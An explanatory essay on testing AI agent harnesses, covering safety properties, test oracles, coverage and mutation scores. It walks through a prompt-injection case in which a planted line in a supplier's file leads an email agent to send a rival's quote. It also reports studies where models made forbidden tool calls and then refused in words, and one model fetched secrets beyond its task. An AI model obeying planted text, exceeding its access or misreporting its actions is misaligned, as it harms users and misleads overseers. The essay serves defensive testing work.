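# Whether automated tests can establish the safety properties of AI agent software

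## What AI agent software is and how it is tested

AI agent software consists of a large language model and the code that lets the model act through tools. A large language model is a program, trained on a great deal of text, that takes a text as input and produces a continuation of it. On its own it can do nothing else. The code around it turns some of that output into actions, such as searching the web, editing files, running commands or sending messages, and often carries out several in a row for one request. Common examples are coding assistants, customer-support bots and personal assistants that handle email.

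Developers call all the code around the model the harness. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists its main jobs: managing the agent's runtime environment, keeping its memory, applying guardrails, coordinating the steps of a task and connecting the model to its tools. Programmers can test the harness like any other software, but the model behaves differently, so agent developers need more than one kind of test.

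### One request, step by step

Take an email agent that works for a project manager. It can list and read the files in one project folder, read her mail, and send messages with attachments. The folder holds price quotes from two rival suppliers, Alder and Birch, and two versions of a budget. The manager has approved her colleague Dana and both suppliers as recipients. She types a request to send Dana the latest budget.

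The harness first builds the prompt, the text that goes into the model. It joins the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool and its arguments, the conversation so far and the new request. This step is deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same prompt.

Then the model runs. The prompt doesn't list the folder's contents, so a sensible output is a call to the tool that lists files. A tool call is structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments. The model generates its output piece by piece, usually with some randomness in each choice, so the same prompt may produce a different tool call on another run, or none.

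The harness now has to make something of that output. In a short example program, Xiong and colleagues show the usual pattern: a loop goes through the tool calls in the model's reply, looks up each name in a table of available tools, decodes the arguments and runs the tool. The lookup fails if the model has produced the name of a tool that does not exist, and the decoding fails if the arguments are malformed, so a careful harness has code for both cases. The email agent also has a permission check between the decoding and the running. Listing the folder passes it easily. The harness runs the tool, adds the file names to the prompt and runs the model again. This time the output is the call that matters:

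```
tool:         send_email
to:           dana
attachments:  ["/work/project/budget-april.xlsx"]
```

The permission check for this tool is a few lines long:

```
function may_send(call, policy):
    if call.to not in policy.approved_recipients:
        return REFUSE
    for path in call.attachments:
        if not inside(full_path(path), policy.project_folder):
            return REFUSE
    return ALLOW
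```

The function `full_path` works out which location a path leads to. Without it, a path such as `/work/project/../private/payroll.xlsx` would get through, because it begins with the name of the project folder but points to a file outside it. The harness hands the message to the mail server if the check returns ALLOW and sends nothing if it returns REFUSE. In both cases it writes the outcome into the prompt and runs the model a third time. The model now outputs a plain sentence for the manager with no tool call, so the loop ends.

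Only the three runs of the model are unpredictable in themselves. The parser, the permission check, the mail tool and the code that adds results to the next prompt are deterministic, but the data they receive comes from the model and often determines which path execution takes through them. Xiong and colleagues call this LLM-dependent harness code (LLM is short for large language model). The term covers every harness statement that depends on a call to the model, directly or through other statements. It excludes code that loads the settings file or opens the connection to the mail server. In the ten open-source agents they analysed, LLM-dependent code made up 22% of the lines on average and 32% of the branches. A branch is one outcome of a decision in the code, like the REFUSE side of the check above.

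The developer of the email agent may not have written all of this. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agent frameworks, which are libraries of ready-made parts for building agents, from the applications that developers build on them. The email agent might take its loop and its parser from a framework and add only the tools and the permission check. The tests of the loop would then be in the framework's project.

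### Prompt injection

Everything the agent reads enters the prompt as text, alongside the instructions from its developer and its user. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by planting instructions in content the agent will read, to make it act for someone other than its user. Suppose Alder's quote contains a line, perhaps in white type on a white page, telling any assistant that processes the file to send Birch's quote to Alder for comparison. When the manager asks for a summary of Alder's offer, the harness puts the file's text, including the planted line, into the prompt, and the model's next output may be a call to `send_email` with Birch's quote attached. The permission check allows the call because the file is in the project folder and Alder is an approved recipient. The harness has worked correctly throughout. The call has the same form as one the manager wanted,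 and it contains no record of where the instruction came from.

A July 2026 Red Hat guide for developers, by Andrew Donheiser, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form field and the database executes them. Donheiser considers prompt injection worse in one respect, because an agent can act on the planted text by calling tools, leaking credentials or sending data out through a web address. His definition is broader than the example above and includes hostile text in the user's own query. That matters for a support bot that faces the public, but the manager has no reason to attack her own email agent. The danger to her comes from what other people write in the files and messages it reads.

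### Three kinds of test

A test is a small program that runs another program and checks the result. Hasan and colleagues describe the usual layout as "arrange, act, assert". The test sets up a situation, runs the code being tested, and compares the outcome with what the programmer expects. Many projects run their tests automatically on every change to the code, a practice called continuous integration.

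A unit test checks one function or module in isolation. For the permission check it could look like this:

```
test "refuses a file outside the project folder":
    policy = { approved_recipients: [dana, alder, birch],
               project_folder: "/work/project" }
    call   = send_email(to: dana,
               attachments: ["/work/project/../private/payroll.xlsx"])

    assert may_send(call, policy) == REFUSE
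```

This test runs the real permission check without the rest of the agent. The programmer wrote the tool call by hand, so no model runs. The test takes a fraction of a second, costs next to nothing and gives the same result every time. It doesn't check whether the harness calls `may_send` before it sends a message.

For that, the developer needs an integration test, an automated check of several real components working together. To run the whole loop the test needs a model, or something in its place. Most often the programmer supplies a mock, a stand-in with scripted answers that replaces a real component:

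```
test "a refused attachment does not leave the agent":
    model = scripted_model([
              send_email(to: dana,
                attachments: ["/work/private/payroll.xlsx"]),
              "I could not send that file." ])
    mail  = fake_mail_server()
    agent = Agent(model, mail, policy)

    agent.run("Send Dana the payroll file")

    assert mail.sent is empty
```

This test uses the real prompt-building code, parser, permission check and loop, but replaces the model and the mail server. The request in the second-to-last step does not affect the outcome, because the scripted model gives its two answers in order whatever the prompt contains. The test therefore establishes what the harness does if a model produces this tool call, but not whether a real model would produce it.

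Projects name these tests differently. Red Hat uses "integration test" for a check that a deployed service is up, with no model involved, and classifies tests that use a scripted model as unit tests. OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, groups unit and integration tests in a single suite, according to *Testing*, its guide for contributors. An older version of the guide describes that suite as fast and stable and says it needs no real keys (credentials for a paid model service). It also tells contributors to keep the integration tests working for the part of the harness that condenses long conversations, because testing helper functions alone is not a sufficient substitute for testing the real code path.

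In a live-model evaluation the real model runs and the test scores its actions:

```
evaluation "sends the latest budget and nothing else":
    model = connect(the model that users get)
    mail  = fake_mail_server()
    agent = Agent(model, mail, policy)

    agent.run("Send Dana the latest budget")

    pass if mail.sent is exactly one message,
            to dana, with budget-april.xlsx attached
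```

Now both the model and the harness are real. The mail server is still a fake, so that the test doesn't send mail to real people, and the test's author has chosen the files in the folder. A developer can use the same setup to test for prompt injection: put Alder's doctored quote in the folder, ask for a summary, and score whether the agent sends out Birch's quote. The result may change from one run to the next, and each run costs money.

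Red Hat's guide opens with an imagined failure that only a test of this sort would catch. A developer ships an update that passes every unit test, but the agent then starts a web search whenever somebody types "Hello". The code is correct, but the model picks the wrong tool. Donheiser proposes a file of fixed queries, each listed with the tools the agent should call, which for "Hello" is none. He would run these queries against the live agent every night because they are too slow and expensive to run on every proposed change. He separates them from tests in which a second language model grades the quality of the agent's reasoning. Both are live-model evaluations in the sense used here, but they use different criteria for a pass.

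One test in OpenClaw's live suite writes a random string to a file, asks the agent to read the file, and checks that the reply repeats the string. A model could hardly guess the string, so a correct reply is good evidence that the tool call worked from end to end. OpenClaw's *Testing live* explains that the project runs this check separately from a simpler one, which sends a prompt straight to the model without the rest of the agent. If the simple check passes and the full one fails, the fault is probably in the harness or in how the model and the harness work together. The older guide orders its suites by increasing realism, with flakiness and cost also increasing, and the live tests rank highest on all three. By design, they are not stable enough for continuous integration, since they depend on real networks, quotas and outages.

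### The spread of open-source agents

OpenClaw also shows how fast such software has spread. It runs on its users' own devices and works through the messaging services they already have. The programmer Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025. On 15 February 2026, the developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) noted that it had 10,000 commits (recorded changes to the code) from 600 contributors and 196,000 stars (bookmarks on the code-hosting site GitHub). By 26 August, it had about 388,000 stars and more than 80,000 commits, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026).

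Stars measure attention, and the number of people who run the program is harder to establish. Xiong and colleagues report 3.2 million monthly active users and more than 500,000 active copies within five months of release, but these figures are rough at best because they come from a statistics page on a site named openclawvps and from the news outlet Trending Topics. Their figures for the code are more reliable, with 851,000 lines and 2,352 tests listed for version 2026.3.28. They don't explain why their introduction puts the harness at "over 196,000 lines", but the difference may depend on what they count as harness.

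On either count, hardly any user will read the code before installing it. The maintainers also struggle to keep up with the changes. They told GitHub that they had received thousands of proposed changes, some from contributors who ran automated "software factories" and had several hundred open, and that they used AI tools to review code that other AI tools had written. When people can read less of the code, automated tests presumably have to catch more of the faults. The rules that the tests check, like the one in `may_send`, are also compromises that a later release may loosen. Steinberger said it was hard to balance convenience with safe defaults, and users complained when the project tightened the restrictions on what the agent could reach.

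Users have to rely on what a project publishes about itself, and some projects advertise how many tests they have. Suppose the email agent comes with a few thousand tests of the kinds above, and all of them pass. What can the manager then conclude about whether the agent will ever send a file to someone who should not have it?

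## Safety properties and the argument from passing tests

The manager wants to know whether the agent will *ever* send a file to the wrong person. Her question covers every run the agent could make, but a test suite makes only a limited number of them. One bad run is enough to disprove some kinds of statement, no test could settle others, and in a few special cases a finite number of passing tests proves the statement.

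### Safety, liveness and comparisons between runs

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished two types of statement to prove about a program. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. In one of his examples, one process puts messages into a buffer while another takes them out. The safety property is that the first process never adds a message to a full buffer and the second never takes one from an empty buffer. "The agent never attaches a file from outside the project folder" is also a safety property, while "Dana eventually gets the budget" is a liveness property.

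"Safety" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. An email agent that never sends anything satisfies every safety property about sending, even though it is useless.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of program states (a run that ends simply repeats its last state for ever) and a property as a set of such runs. A program has the property if all its possible runs belong to the set. Their definition of safety then amounts to this:

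```
P is a safety property if, for every run r that is not in P,
there is a point i such that
    (the first i states of r) + (any continuation at all)
is not in P either.
```

So every violation happens at an identifiable moment, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo it. In the lecture slides *Safety and Liveness*, Tripakis (2019) calls the opening part of a run that contains the violation a bad prefix. Once the agent has sent the payroll file out through the mail server, it can apologise, recall the message or shut itself down, but the run still breaks the rule.

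Tests are good at refuting safety properties because a bad prefix is finite, so one recorded run can contain it and show that the property is false. A pass is much weaker evidence. It shows only that this run, with these inputs, contained no bad prefix before the test stopped monitoring.

Liveness properties are harder still to test. Alpern and Schneider define a liveness property as one that every partial run can still go on to satisfy. However long Dana has waited, the budget could still arrive, so no finite test can refute "Dana eventually gets the budget". In practice, programmers set a deadline. A test that fails if Dana has no message after thirty seconds checks a different property, "Dana gets the budget within thirty seconds", which is a safety property because the deadline passes at a definite moment. Many requirements combine safety and liveness. For example, "The agent sends each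 external email once a person has approved it, and not before" forbids sending an email before approval and requires sending it afterwards. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property combines a safety part and a liveness part.

Some security requirements are harder still, because no single run breaks them. Suppose the manager wants the agent's emails to Alder to reveal nothing about Birch's price, and the agent writes to Alder, "We would hope for an offer below 40,000." Whether that is a leak depends on whether the agent would have written the same sentence if Birch had quoted a different price, which can't be determined from the email alone. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, gave the name hyperproperty to requirements on the whole set of a system's runs. An ordinary property classifies each run as acceptable or unacceptable on its own, whereas a hyperproperty classifies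 whole systems, so whether it allows one run may depend on which other runs the system can produce.

The standard example is noninterference, a policy under which the actions of users with secret clearance have no effect on what users without it can observe. Another is a limit on average response time over all runs, since one slow response is acceptable if the others are quick enough. By contrast, "the system may not write to the network after reading from a file" is an ordinary safety property. It is a crude way to protect secrets, but one can check each run separately for violations.

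To test a hyperproperty, a developer has to compare runs. She can run the agent twice with identical inputs except for Birch's price, and look for a difference in what Alder receives. If the system is otherwise deterministic, a difference refutes the property. With a language model, a difference is only weak evidence, because two emails to Alder would probably differ in wording anyway. She would need many runs at each price to see whether the emails vary with it. Finite testing can't refute one version of the property, generalized noninterference, which requires that for any two runs of the system there is a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the public events of the other. A tester who hasn't seen that third run can't conclude that the system is unable to produce it.

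Self-composition, a technique Schneider describes in *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)*, avoids some of these problems by turning certain hyperproperties into ordinary properties of a derived system, in the simplest case two copies of the original side by side. But hyperproperties raise another problem for software that is constantly revised. If a new release can only do things that the old release could also do, every ordinary property of the old release still holds, but a hyperproperty such as secrecy may not. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing at random. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A version that always outputs the secret bit does nothing the original couldn't do, yet it reveals the secret. A developer who makes an agent more predictable, for example by turning down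 the randomness of its model, therefore can't assume that its secrecy properties still hold.

### Four properties of the email agent

The manager might ask for four guarantees. A harness can enforce only some of them regardless of what text the model produces, though all four look alike on a features page.

| Requirement | What would break it | Can the harness guarantee it for every model output? |
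|---|---|---|
| The agent attaches no file from outside the project folder | A message leaves with such a file | Yes |
| The agent writes no secret to its log | A log line contains a secret | Yes for a fixed list of strings. For anything derived from them, only if the secret never reaches the model |
| A person approves each external email | An external message leaves without a matching approval | Yes for the approval step, not for the person's attention |
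| The agent ignores instructions found in documents | No single event: the test is whether the agent would have acted differently without the instruction | No |

The rule about attachments is the clearest. The harness has the path of every attachment before it sends anything, so the developer can state the property as "for every tool call the model could possibly output, no message leaves with a file from outside the folder". This property covers any output, so the quality of the model doesn't matter. An integration test can therefore use a scripted model, because an output that a programmer typed by hand is as fair a test as one from a real model. However, the rule doesn't cover text that the model copies out of a file into the body of the email.

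Keeping secrets out of the log is harder because "secret" can mean several things. If it means the mail account's password, the harness can search every log line for that exact string and blank it out. A model that has seen the password could still output it backwards, or split over two lines, and the filter would miss it. "The log reveals nothing about the password" is a hyperproperty of the sort Clarkson and Schneider describe. The harness can guarantee it simply by keeping the password in the code that connects to the mail server and out of both the prompt and the logger. It can't do the same for the supplier's prices, because the agent needs those to do its job.

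Human approval is mostly a safety property of the harness, provided that the developer decides what each approval applies to. Suppose a manager clicks "approve" on a line reading "Send Dana the budget", and the harness then sends whatever the model's next tool call contains. The record would show an approval for every message, even though the manager had approved none of the actual messages. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (Creadore, 2026) describes an agent harness called Praxa, which avoids this by tying each approval to a fixed form of the exact action instead of a later paraphrase. However, no harness can ensure that the manager reads the message before approving it.

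The last requirement depends on the model, and it is probably the one users care about most after reading about prompt injection. It resembles noninterference, in that removing the planted line from Alder's quote should not change what the agent does. But the agent must react to the rest of the document to summarise it, and nobody has found a clear way to separate content from instructions. "Please reply by Friday" in a supplier's letter is an instruction, and the manager would want to hear about it. A scripted model can't test this property, because the result depends on what a real model outputs after reading the planted line.

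Developers can often replace such a requirement with one the harness can check. "The agent never sends one supplier's quote to the other supplier" is a plain safety property, and `may_send` could enforce it with a list of permitted recipients for each file, though it currently doesn't. This rule would block one harmful result of obeying a planted instruction, but the agent may still obey the instruction in other ways, such as by leaving Birch's lower price out of a summary.

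### What a finite number of tests can prove

Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. This is a good rule of thumb but false as a general statement, though people often quote it as if it were a theorem.

John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart answered it five years later in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, where they proved that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors. Their theorem requires the criterion for picking test sets to be reliable and valid. A criterion is reliable if the test sets that meet it either all pass or all fail. It is valid if, whenever the program contains an error, at least one test set that meets the criterion exposes it. If a criterion is both reliable and valid and one test set that meets it passes, the program is correct. If the program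 had an error, some test set that meets the criterion would fail because the criterion is valid, and then all of them, including the one that passed, would fail because it is reliable.

It is hard to know whether a criterion is both valid and reliable. Take `may_send` and the criterion "at least one path inside the project folder and at least one outside it". Suppose the programmer forgot to call `full_path`, so the function only compares the beginning of the text. The test passes if the tester picks `/work/private/payroll.xlsx` as the outside path, but fails with `/work/project/../private/payroll.xlsx`. The criterion is valid because some set of tests that meets it exposes the fault, but it isn't reliable because other sets don't. Goodenough and Gerhart showed by example that testing every statement, every condition or even every path through a program is usually not enough to make a test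 reliable.

The survey *Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997) reports a further objection that Elaine Weyuker and Thomas Ostrand published in 1980: for any given program, every criterion is either reliable or valid. If a criterion is not valid, the program has an error that no qualifying test set exposes, so all of those sets pass and the criterion is reliable. Which of the two conditions fails therefore depends on the program's errors, which the tester doesn't know yet. According to the survey, research then shifted from ideal criteria to practical approximations, of which code coverage is the most familiar.

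There is one criterion that is always reliable and valid, and that is to test every input. Sometimes this is easy. Imagine that the email agent grows to six tools and that a small function decides whether a call may go ahead. It takes the tool, the trust level of whoever made the request (the manager, a colleague or an outsider) and whether a person has approved the call. That makes 6 × 3 × 2 = 36 cases:

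```
test "every case in the permission table":
    for tool in all_tools:                  # 6
        for trust in trust_levels:          # 3
            for approved in [yes, no]:      # 2
                assert permitted(tool, trust, approved)
                       == table[tool, trust, approved]
```

If this test passes, the function agrees with the table, and Dijkstra's remark doesn't apply. The proof assumes that the 36 rows are the ones the manager would want, which she can check by reading them. It also assumes that the function depends only on its three arguments, and not on anything else, such as the time of day, a settings file or another process that changes the table while the function runs. Lamport considered exhaustive testing impossible for programs with several processes, because their steps can occur in an enormous number of orders. The test also doesn't show that the rest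 of the harness passes the function the right trust level.

The possible paths of an attachment, however, are too numerous to test one by one. Capital and small letters, digits, the full stop and the slash make 64 symbols, so there are 64^100, or about 10^180, paths of exactly 100 characters. A computer checking a billion paths every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^27.

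Property-based testing sits between these extremes. The programmer writes down a rule that should hold for all inputs, and a tool generates inputs, often at random, and looks for one that breaks it. Koen Claessen and John Hughes made the method popular with QuickCheck, a tool they published in 2000. For attachments the rule could look like this:

```
property "no path outside the folder gets through":
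    for any path generated by path_generator:
        if may_send(send_email(dana, [path]), policy) == ALLOW:
            assert location_on_disk(path) is under "/work/project/"
```

What the test finds depends almost entirely on the generator. If it picks 100 characters at random from the 64 symbols, only about one path in 170,000 contains the sequence `/../`, so a run of a thousand cases would almost certainly never try this obvious trick. If it instead joins six pieces with slashes, and draws each piece from a list of eight that includes `..`, more than half of the paths contain `..`. There are only 8^6 = 262,144 such paths, so a computer can test them all. That would again be a proof, but only for paths built this way. It would not cover a path with an unusual character, or one that runs through a link to another folder, unless the programmer had thought to put it on the list. Property-based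 testing is much better than a handful of examples at finding mistakes nobody had in mind, but it still relies on someone to describe where the mistakes might be.

### The argument from a passing suite to safety

Very little agent software has only 36 cases, so anyone who infers safety from a passing suite needs some other bridge from the runs in the tests to all the runs in use. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

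1. **The check decides the property.** A test passes only if the property held in that run.
2. **The tests exercise the relevant code.** Every part of the software that could cause a violation runs in some test, which developers usually try to show with coverage figures.
3. **Behaviour repeats.** Software that behaved well in a test behaves the same way when the same situation comes up again. With a live model there is at best a failure rate.
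4. **The test inputs stand for the inputs in use.** Anything that users, documents or attackers feed the agent resembles some test input in every way that matters. An attacker who knows the defence will look for an input that doesn't.
5. **What was tested is what is deployed.** The code, the model, the settings and the permissions are the same.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Suppose the deployed agent sends the payroll file to Alder. The same software went through the tests (5), and some test gave it an input that was similar in the ways that matter (4) and ran the code responsible (2). The agent must have done the same thing in that test (3), so the check would have caught it (1) and the test would have failed. No test failed, so the deployed agent will not send the file to Alder. The argument fails if any one premise is false, and the test results would not reveal this because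 every test would still pass.

The case for reasoning this way is better than Dijkstra's remark suggests. Most of a harness is ordinary code that does not depend on the model's output. Its behaviour is repeatable almost by definition, and people trust similar code in banks and lifts because it has been tested and reviewed. A project can also run the suite on the exact package it releases, so that it ships what it tested. The test inputs don't have to look like the real inputs if the code treats whole groups of inputs alike. `may_send` has one loop and two places where it can refuse, so a programmer who has read it needs to test perhaps a dozen well-chosen paths, rather than 10^180, to be fairly sure of it. Suites also improve with use, since a careful team adds a test for each bug it finds. For a volunteer project that gets thousands of proposed changes, the realistic alternative to tests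 is more likely to be nothing at all than a mathematical proof.

A defender can also point out that the argument concludes only that violations are unlikely, so each premise need only be roughly true. This is fair, and the dispute should then be about how true each premise is for a particular property of a particular agent. The argument is strong for "no attachment from outside the folder", which concerns a few lines of deterministic code, but weak at nearly every step for "ignores instructions found in documents".

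Creadore, the developer of Praxa, reports that it passed all 1,027 of its unit tests, but writes in the same abstract that the evidence does not establish adversarial security or production safety. He separates questions that test reports tend to merge, including whether the source code contains the intended rule, whether tests exercise it, whether it holds in the environment where the software runs, and whether observation after release shows any benefit or reduction in harm. Passing unit tests help answer the early questions but can't answer the one about effects after release.

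### Whether the check decides the property

Every test needs an oracle, the part that decides whether the outcome counts as a pass. In the unit test for `may_send`, the oracle is a single comparison with REFUSE, so little can go wrong. Oracles for whole agents have caused much more trouble, particularly in tests of whether an agent declined to do something harmful.

One method is to examine what the agent wrote. AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, includes a prompt that has a small language model classify whether the whole of a given message from the agent is a refusal. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reproduces this prompt. In that paper's experiment, the scorer applied it to each of the agent's messages and counted the run as refused if any of them got a "Yes". An agent that emailed the payroll file and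 then wrote a short message regretting that it could not help would count as having refused. AgentHarm's designers knew that refusals sometimes come after several tool calls, and they score completed harm separately on the same runs. The refusal rate can mislead when it is quoted without that score.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026), an evaluation of security agents, uses a stricter refusal detector, which it calls a heuristic. The detector matches apologies and policy phrases, but only in turns where the agent makes no tool call. The paper counts refusals differently on its two benchmarks. On one, a run counts as refused only if it failed and its final turn matches. On the other, any matching turn is enough, so a run can count as refused and still earn points for a correct answer.

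*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) scored models' final messages and tool calls separately in the same runs. Six models that were current in February 2026 received mock tools in fields such as finance, education and law, along with requests for data they should not touch. Rules determined whether a tool call was forbidden, and text patterns determined whether the final message was a refusal. Even when the system prompt told the model to check that each action was authorised before calling any tool, the model refused in its final message after making a forbidden call in 219 of roughly 4,500 runs. Under a prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused 266 times, and in 211 of those runs (79%) it had also made a forbidden call. The share for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 7%, so the problem varies widely between models.

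One could reasonably object to calling all of these runs failures. Cartagena and Teixeira counted a final message as safe only if it also contained none of the personal data they had planted, so in the 219 runs the model queried records it shouldn't have but kept their contents out of its answer. Some of the calls may have been exploratory, as they acknowledge. The agent satisfied the property "no personal data appears in the answer" but violated the property "nobody queries patient records without authorisation". An oracle that checks only the final message can determine whether the first property holds, but not the second, and a reader can't tell from a reported result of "refused" which property the tester had in mind.

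Testing a model in plain chat, without tools, is an even weaker check. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared matched versions of the same harmful requests, one for chat and others for a model with tools. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call in the ordinary version with tools. The study covered five open models of modest size, and because the versions also differ in wording, Gupta and colleagues don't attribute the whole gap to the tools. This hardly matters for the oracle question, because a chat refusal was still a poor predictor of what the same model did with tools. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found a similar pattern in other open models, which issued a search request before declining in words, and concluded that a written refusal is not proof that the model withheld the call.

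Checking tool calls is therefore a better oracle than checking prose, but it has problems of its own. Gupta and colleagues use twenty small functions that inspect the name and arguments of each call. Some look for words such as "evade" or "bypass" in the arguments, and would miss a harmful call phrased without such words. An agent that does nothing also passes a suite that checks only for the absence of bad calls. Command R made unsafe calls on only about 11% of harmful requests, the lowest rate of the five models Gupta and colleagues tested, but it called a tool on only 11% of those requests, and every one of the calls was unsafe. Cartagena and Teixeira found the same problem. When they left out the runs without any tool call, the share of safe runs under a neutral prompt fell from between 21% and 80% to between 11% and 24%. This is why the live-model evaluation of the email agent requires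 exactly one message, to Dana, with the right file attached.

In both studies the tools were stand-ins or the calls never ran, so the score measures what a model attempted. Execution-grounded testing also checks what changed. In *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines*, Ge, Sun and colleagues (2026) run each test of a coding agent in a fresh container, an isolated software environment, and record its tool calls, running processes and every file change. They define what counts as evidence for each unsafe operation. If the operation is to add a line to a start-up script, the evidence is the altered script. The agent's own account doesn't affect whether the test counts the operation as done. The method also distinguishes an agent that declined from one that tried and failed, which a check for harm alone would not. This matters because an agent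 that is safe only because it fails may become unsafe when someone installs a better model.

Even a record of effects can mislead if it comes from the wrong source. Creadore's scheme does not accept a mail provider's acknowledgement as proof that a message was sent, and it marks a timed-out request "uncertain" until the harness has looked up the result by a separate route. A test that relies on the agent's own log would record a timeout as "not sent", even though Alder might have received the message. The oracle also covers only the effects that somebody thought to record. The email agent's integration test asserts that `mail.sent` is empty. If a later release adds a web-search tool, the agent could leak a payroll figure in a search query and the assertion would still hold.

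Fairly ordinary mistakes in an assertion can do the same damage. Each of these lines could appear in a test named "does not send private files":

```
assert may_send.was_called              # true even if the harness ignores the result
assert mail.sent[0].to == dana          # true even if a second message goes to Alder
assert "could not send" in reply        # checks the model's words, not the mail server
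```

Timing can also cause false passes. If the harness queues outgoing messages and sends them a second later, a test that checks the mail server as soon as the agent finishes will find nothing there, even if a forbidden message is in the queue. The test passes because it ends before the bad prefix is complete.

Mistakes are hardest to notice when the test shares them with the code. Suppose the function `inside`, which `may_send` uses, only checks whether a path begins with the text `/work/project`. It would then wrongly accept the folder `/work/project-private`. If the programmer also uses `inside` in the property-based test's oracle, the code and the oracle will agree on every input, so a million generated cases will not reveal the mistake. The oracle has to determine the answer another way, for example by opening the file and getting its location from the operating system.

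Cartagena and Teixeira ran 779 unit tests on the rules their benchmark uses to classify tool calls, and report that the rules got every case right. When they ran the models on legitimate requests, where the rules should never have fired, the rules fired in 147 of 3,887 runs. In one of these, the task was to check a single setting, and the model, DeepSeek V3.2, found it and then fetched the entire configuration, secrets included. The unit tests had confirmed that the rules matched the list of forbidden calls, but could not show whether that list separated harmful behaviour from harmless excess. Because the same rules also blocked calls when the researchers switched enforcement on, any harmful call missing from the list would have gone through, and the benchmark would have scored it as safe.

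## What code coverage and mutation scores show

A passing test suite is evidence that an agent is safe only if the tests run the relevant code, since a test cannot detect a fault in code it never runs. Line and branch coverage measure how much of the code runs during the tests. The mutation score is the share of deliberately introduced faults that make at least one test fail.

### Three measures of one small guard

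Line coverage is the share of the program's lines that run at least once while the tests run. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that occur at least once, so a simple `if` has two branches, one for true and one for false. Suppose the email agent checked attachments with this guard, which is cruder than `may_send`:

```
function allowed(path):
    if path.starts_with("/project"):
        return ALLOW
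    return REFUSE
```

The programmer writes two tests:

```
test 1:   assert allowed("/project/budget.xlsx")  == ALLOW
test 2:   assert allowed("/private/payroll.xlsx") == REFUSE
```

Test 1 alone runs three of the four lines and one of the two branches, so line coverage is 75% and branch coverage is 50%. Adding test 2 raises both figures to 100%, and both tests pass. But like the careless version of `inside`, the guard wrongly accepts `/project-old/payroll.xlsx`, because that path also begins with `/project`.

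Tests can reach full line coverage without full branch coverage. If the guard first set its answer to REFUSE and changed it to ALLOW inside the `if`, test 1 alone would run every line, but the condition would never be false. Branch coverage would reveal that gap.

To get a mutation score, a tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. The altered copies are called mutants. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the altered one, and the score is the share of mutants that the suite kills. Here are six mutants of the guard:

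| Change to the guard | Test 1 | Test 2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the condition | fails | fails | killed |
| Make the condition always true | passes | fails | killed |
| Make the condition always false | fails | passes | killed |
| Replace `"/project"` with an empty text | passes | fails | killed |
| Replace `starts_with` with `contains` | passes | passes | survives |
| Replace `"/project"` with `"/project/"` | passes | passes | survives |

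The mutation score is four out of six, or 67%. One surviving mutant, the version with `contains`, is easy to catch with a third test. It accepts `/backup/project/payroll.xlsx`, so a test that expects REFUSE for that path passes on the original guard and fails on the mutant.

To kill the version with the extra slash, the programmer needs a path for which it and the real guard give different results, which means one that begins with `/project` and doesn't continue with a slash. She writes a test that expects REFUSE for `/project-old/payroll.xlsx`, and it fails on the real guard. The extra slash, inserted as a fault, fixes the guard. Once she adds it to the real guard, the same test will fail if anyone removes it.

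This only works if somebody makes that particular change. Mutation tools apply a fixed list of general alterations, such as reversing conditions and changing constants, and would be unlikely to add a slash to the end of a folder name. Without the last row of the table, the three tests would kill all five mutants. The guard would then have 100% line coverage, branch coverage and mutation score, but it would still let the agent send files from `/project-old`.

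All three measures also fail to detect missing code. Suppose a later release lets the agent attach files to calendar invitations, and the developer forgets to call the guard there. The guard's coverage stays at 100%. Tests can also cover every line of the calendar code, because coverage counts only lines that exist.

### Ten agents measured

Xiong and colleagues applied these measures to ten open-source agents. They chose projects with at least 10,000 stars, a release within the previous 18 months and a test suite they could run. Most of the ten write or review code. The others include OpenClaw, Browser Use (which operates a web browser) and GPT Researcher (which compiles research reports).

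They were mainly interested in the LLM-dependent harness code, whose data or branches depend on the model's output. They say they measured it separately because it has to handle an enormous range of possible inputs, and because *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), a study of user-reported problems, had found that many agent failures arise where the model and the harness interact.

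To find the code, they wrote a program that analyses an agent's source without running it. The program first marks the value returned by each call to a model. It then marks each statement that uses a marked value, and each statement where a marked value determines whether it runs. It follows values through assignments, object fields, function arguments and return values, and repeats until a pass marks nothing new. In the email agent, it would start at the model's reply, follow the tool call through the parser into `may_send`, and mark both lines that return REFUSE. It would not mark the line that loads the policy from a settings file.

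The results, rounded to whole percentages, were these:

| Agent | Tests | Line coverage, whole project | Line coverage, LLM-dependent code | Branch coverage, LLM-dependent code | Mutation score, LLM-dependent code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 595 | 72% | 93% | 83% | 71% |
| Roo Code | 549 | 57% | 68% | 62% | 61% |
| OpenClaw | 2,352 | 60% | 57% | 51% | 53% |
| OpenHands | 2,646 | 67% | 55% | 53% | 42% |
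| Aider | 489 | 59% | 54% | 49% | 35% |
| SWE-agent | 90 | 59% | 45% | 44% | 24% |
| Browser Use | 869 | 38% | 28% | 25% | 25% |
| PR-Agent | 478 | 38% | 27% | 26% | 17% |
| GPT Researcher | 47 | 26% | 11% | 11% | 4% |
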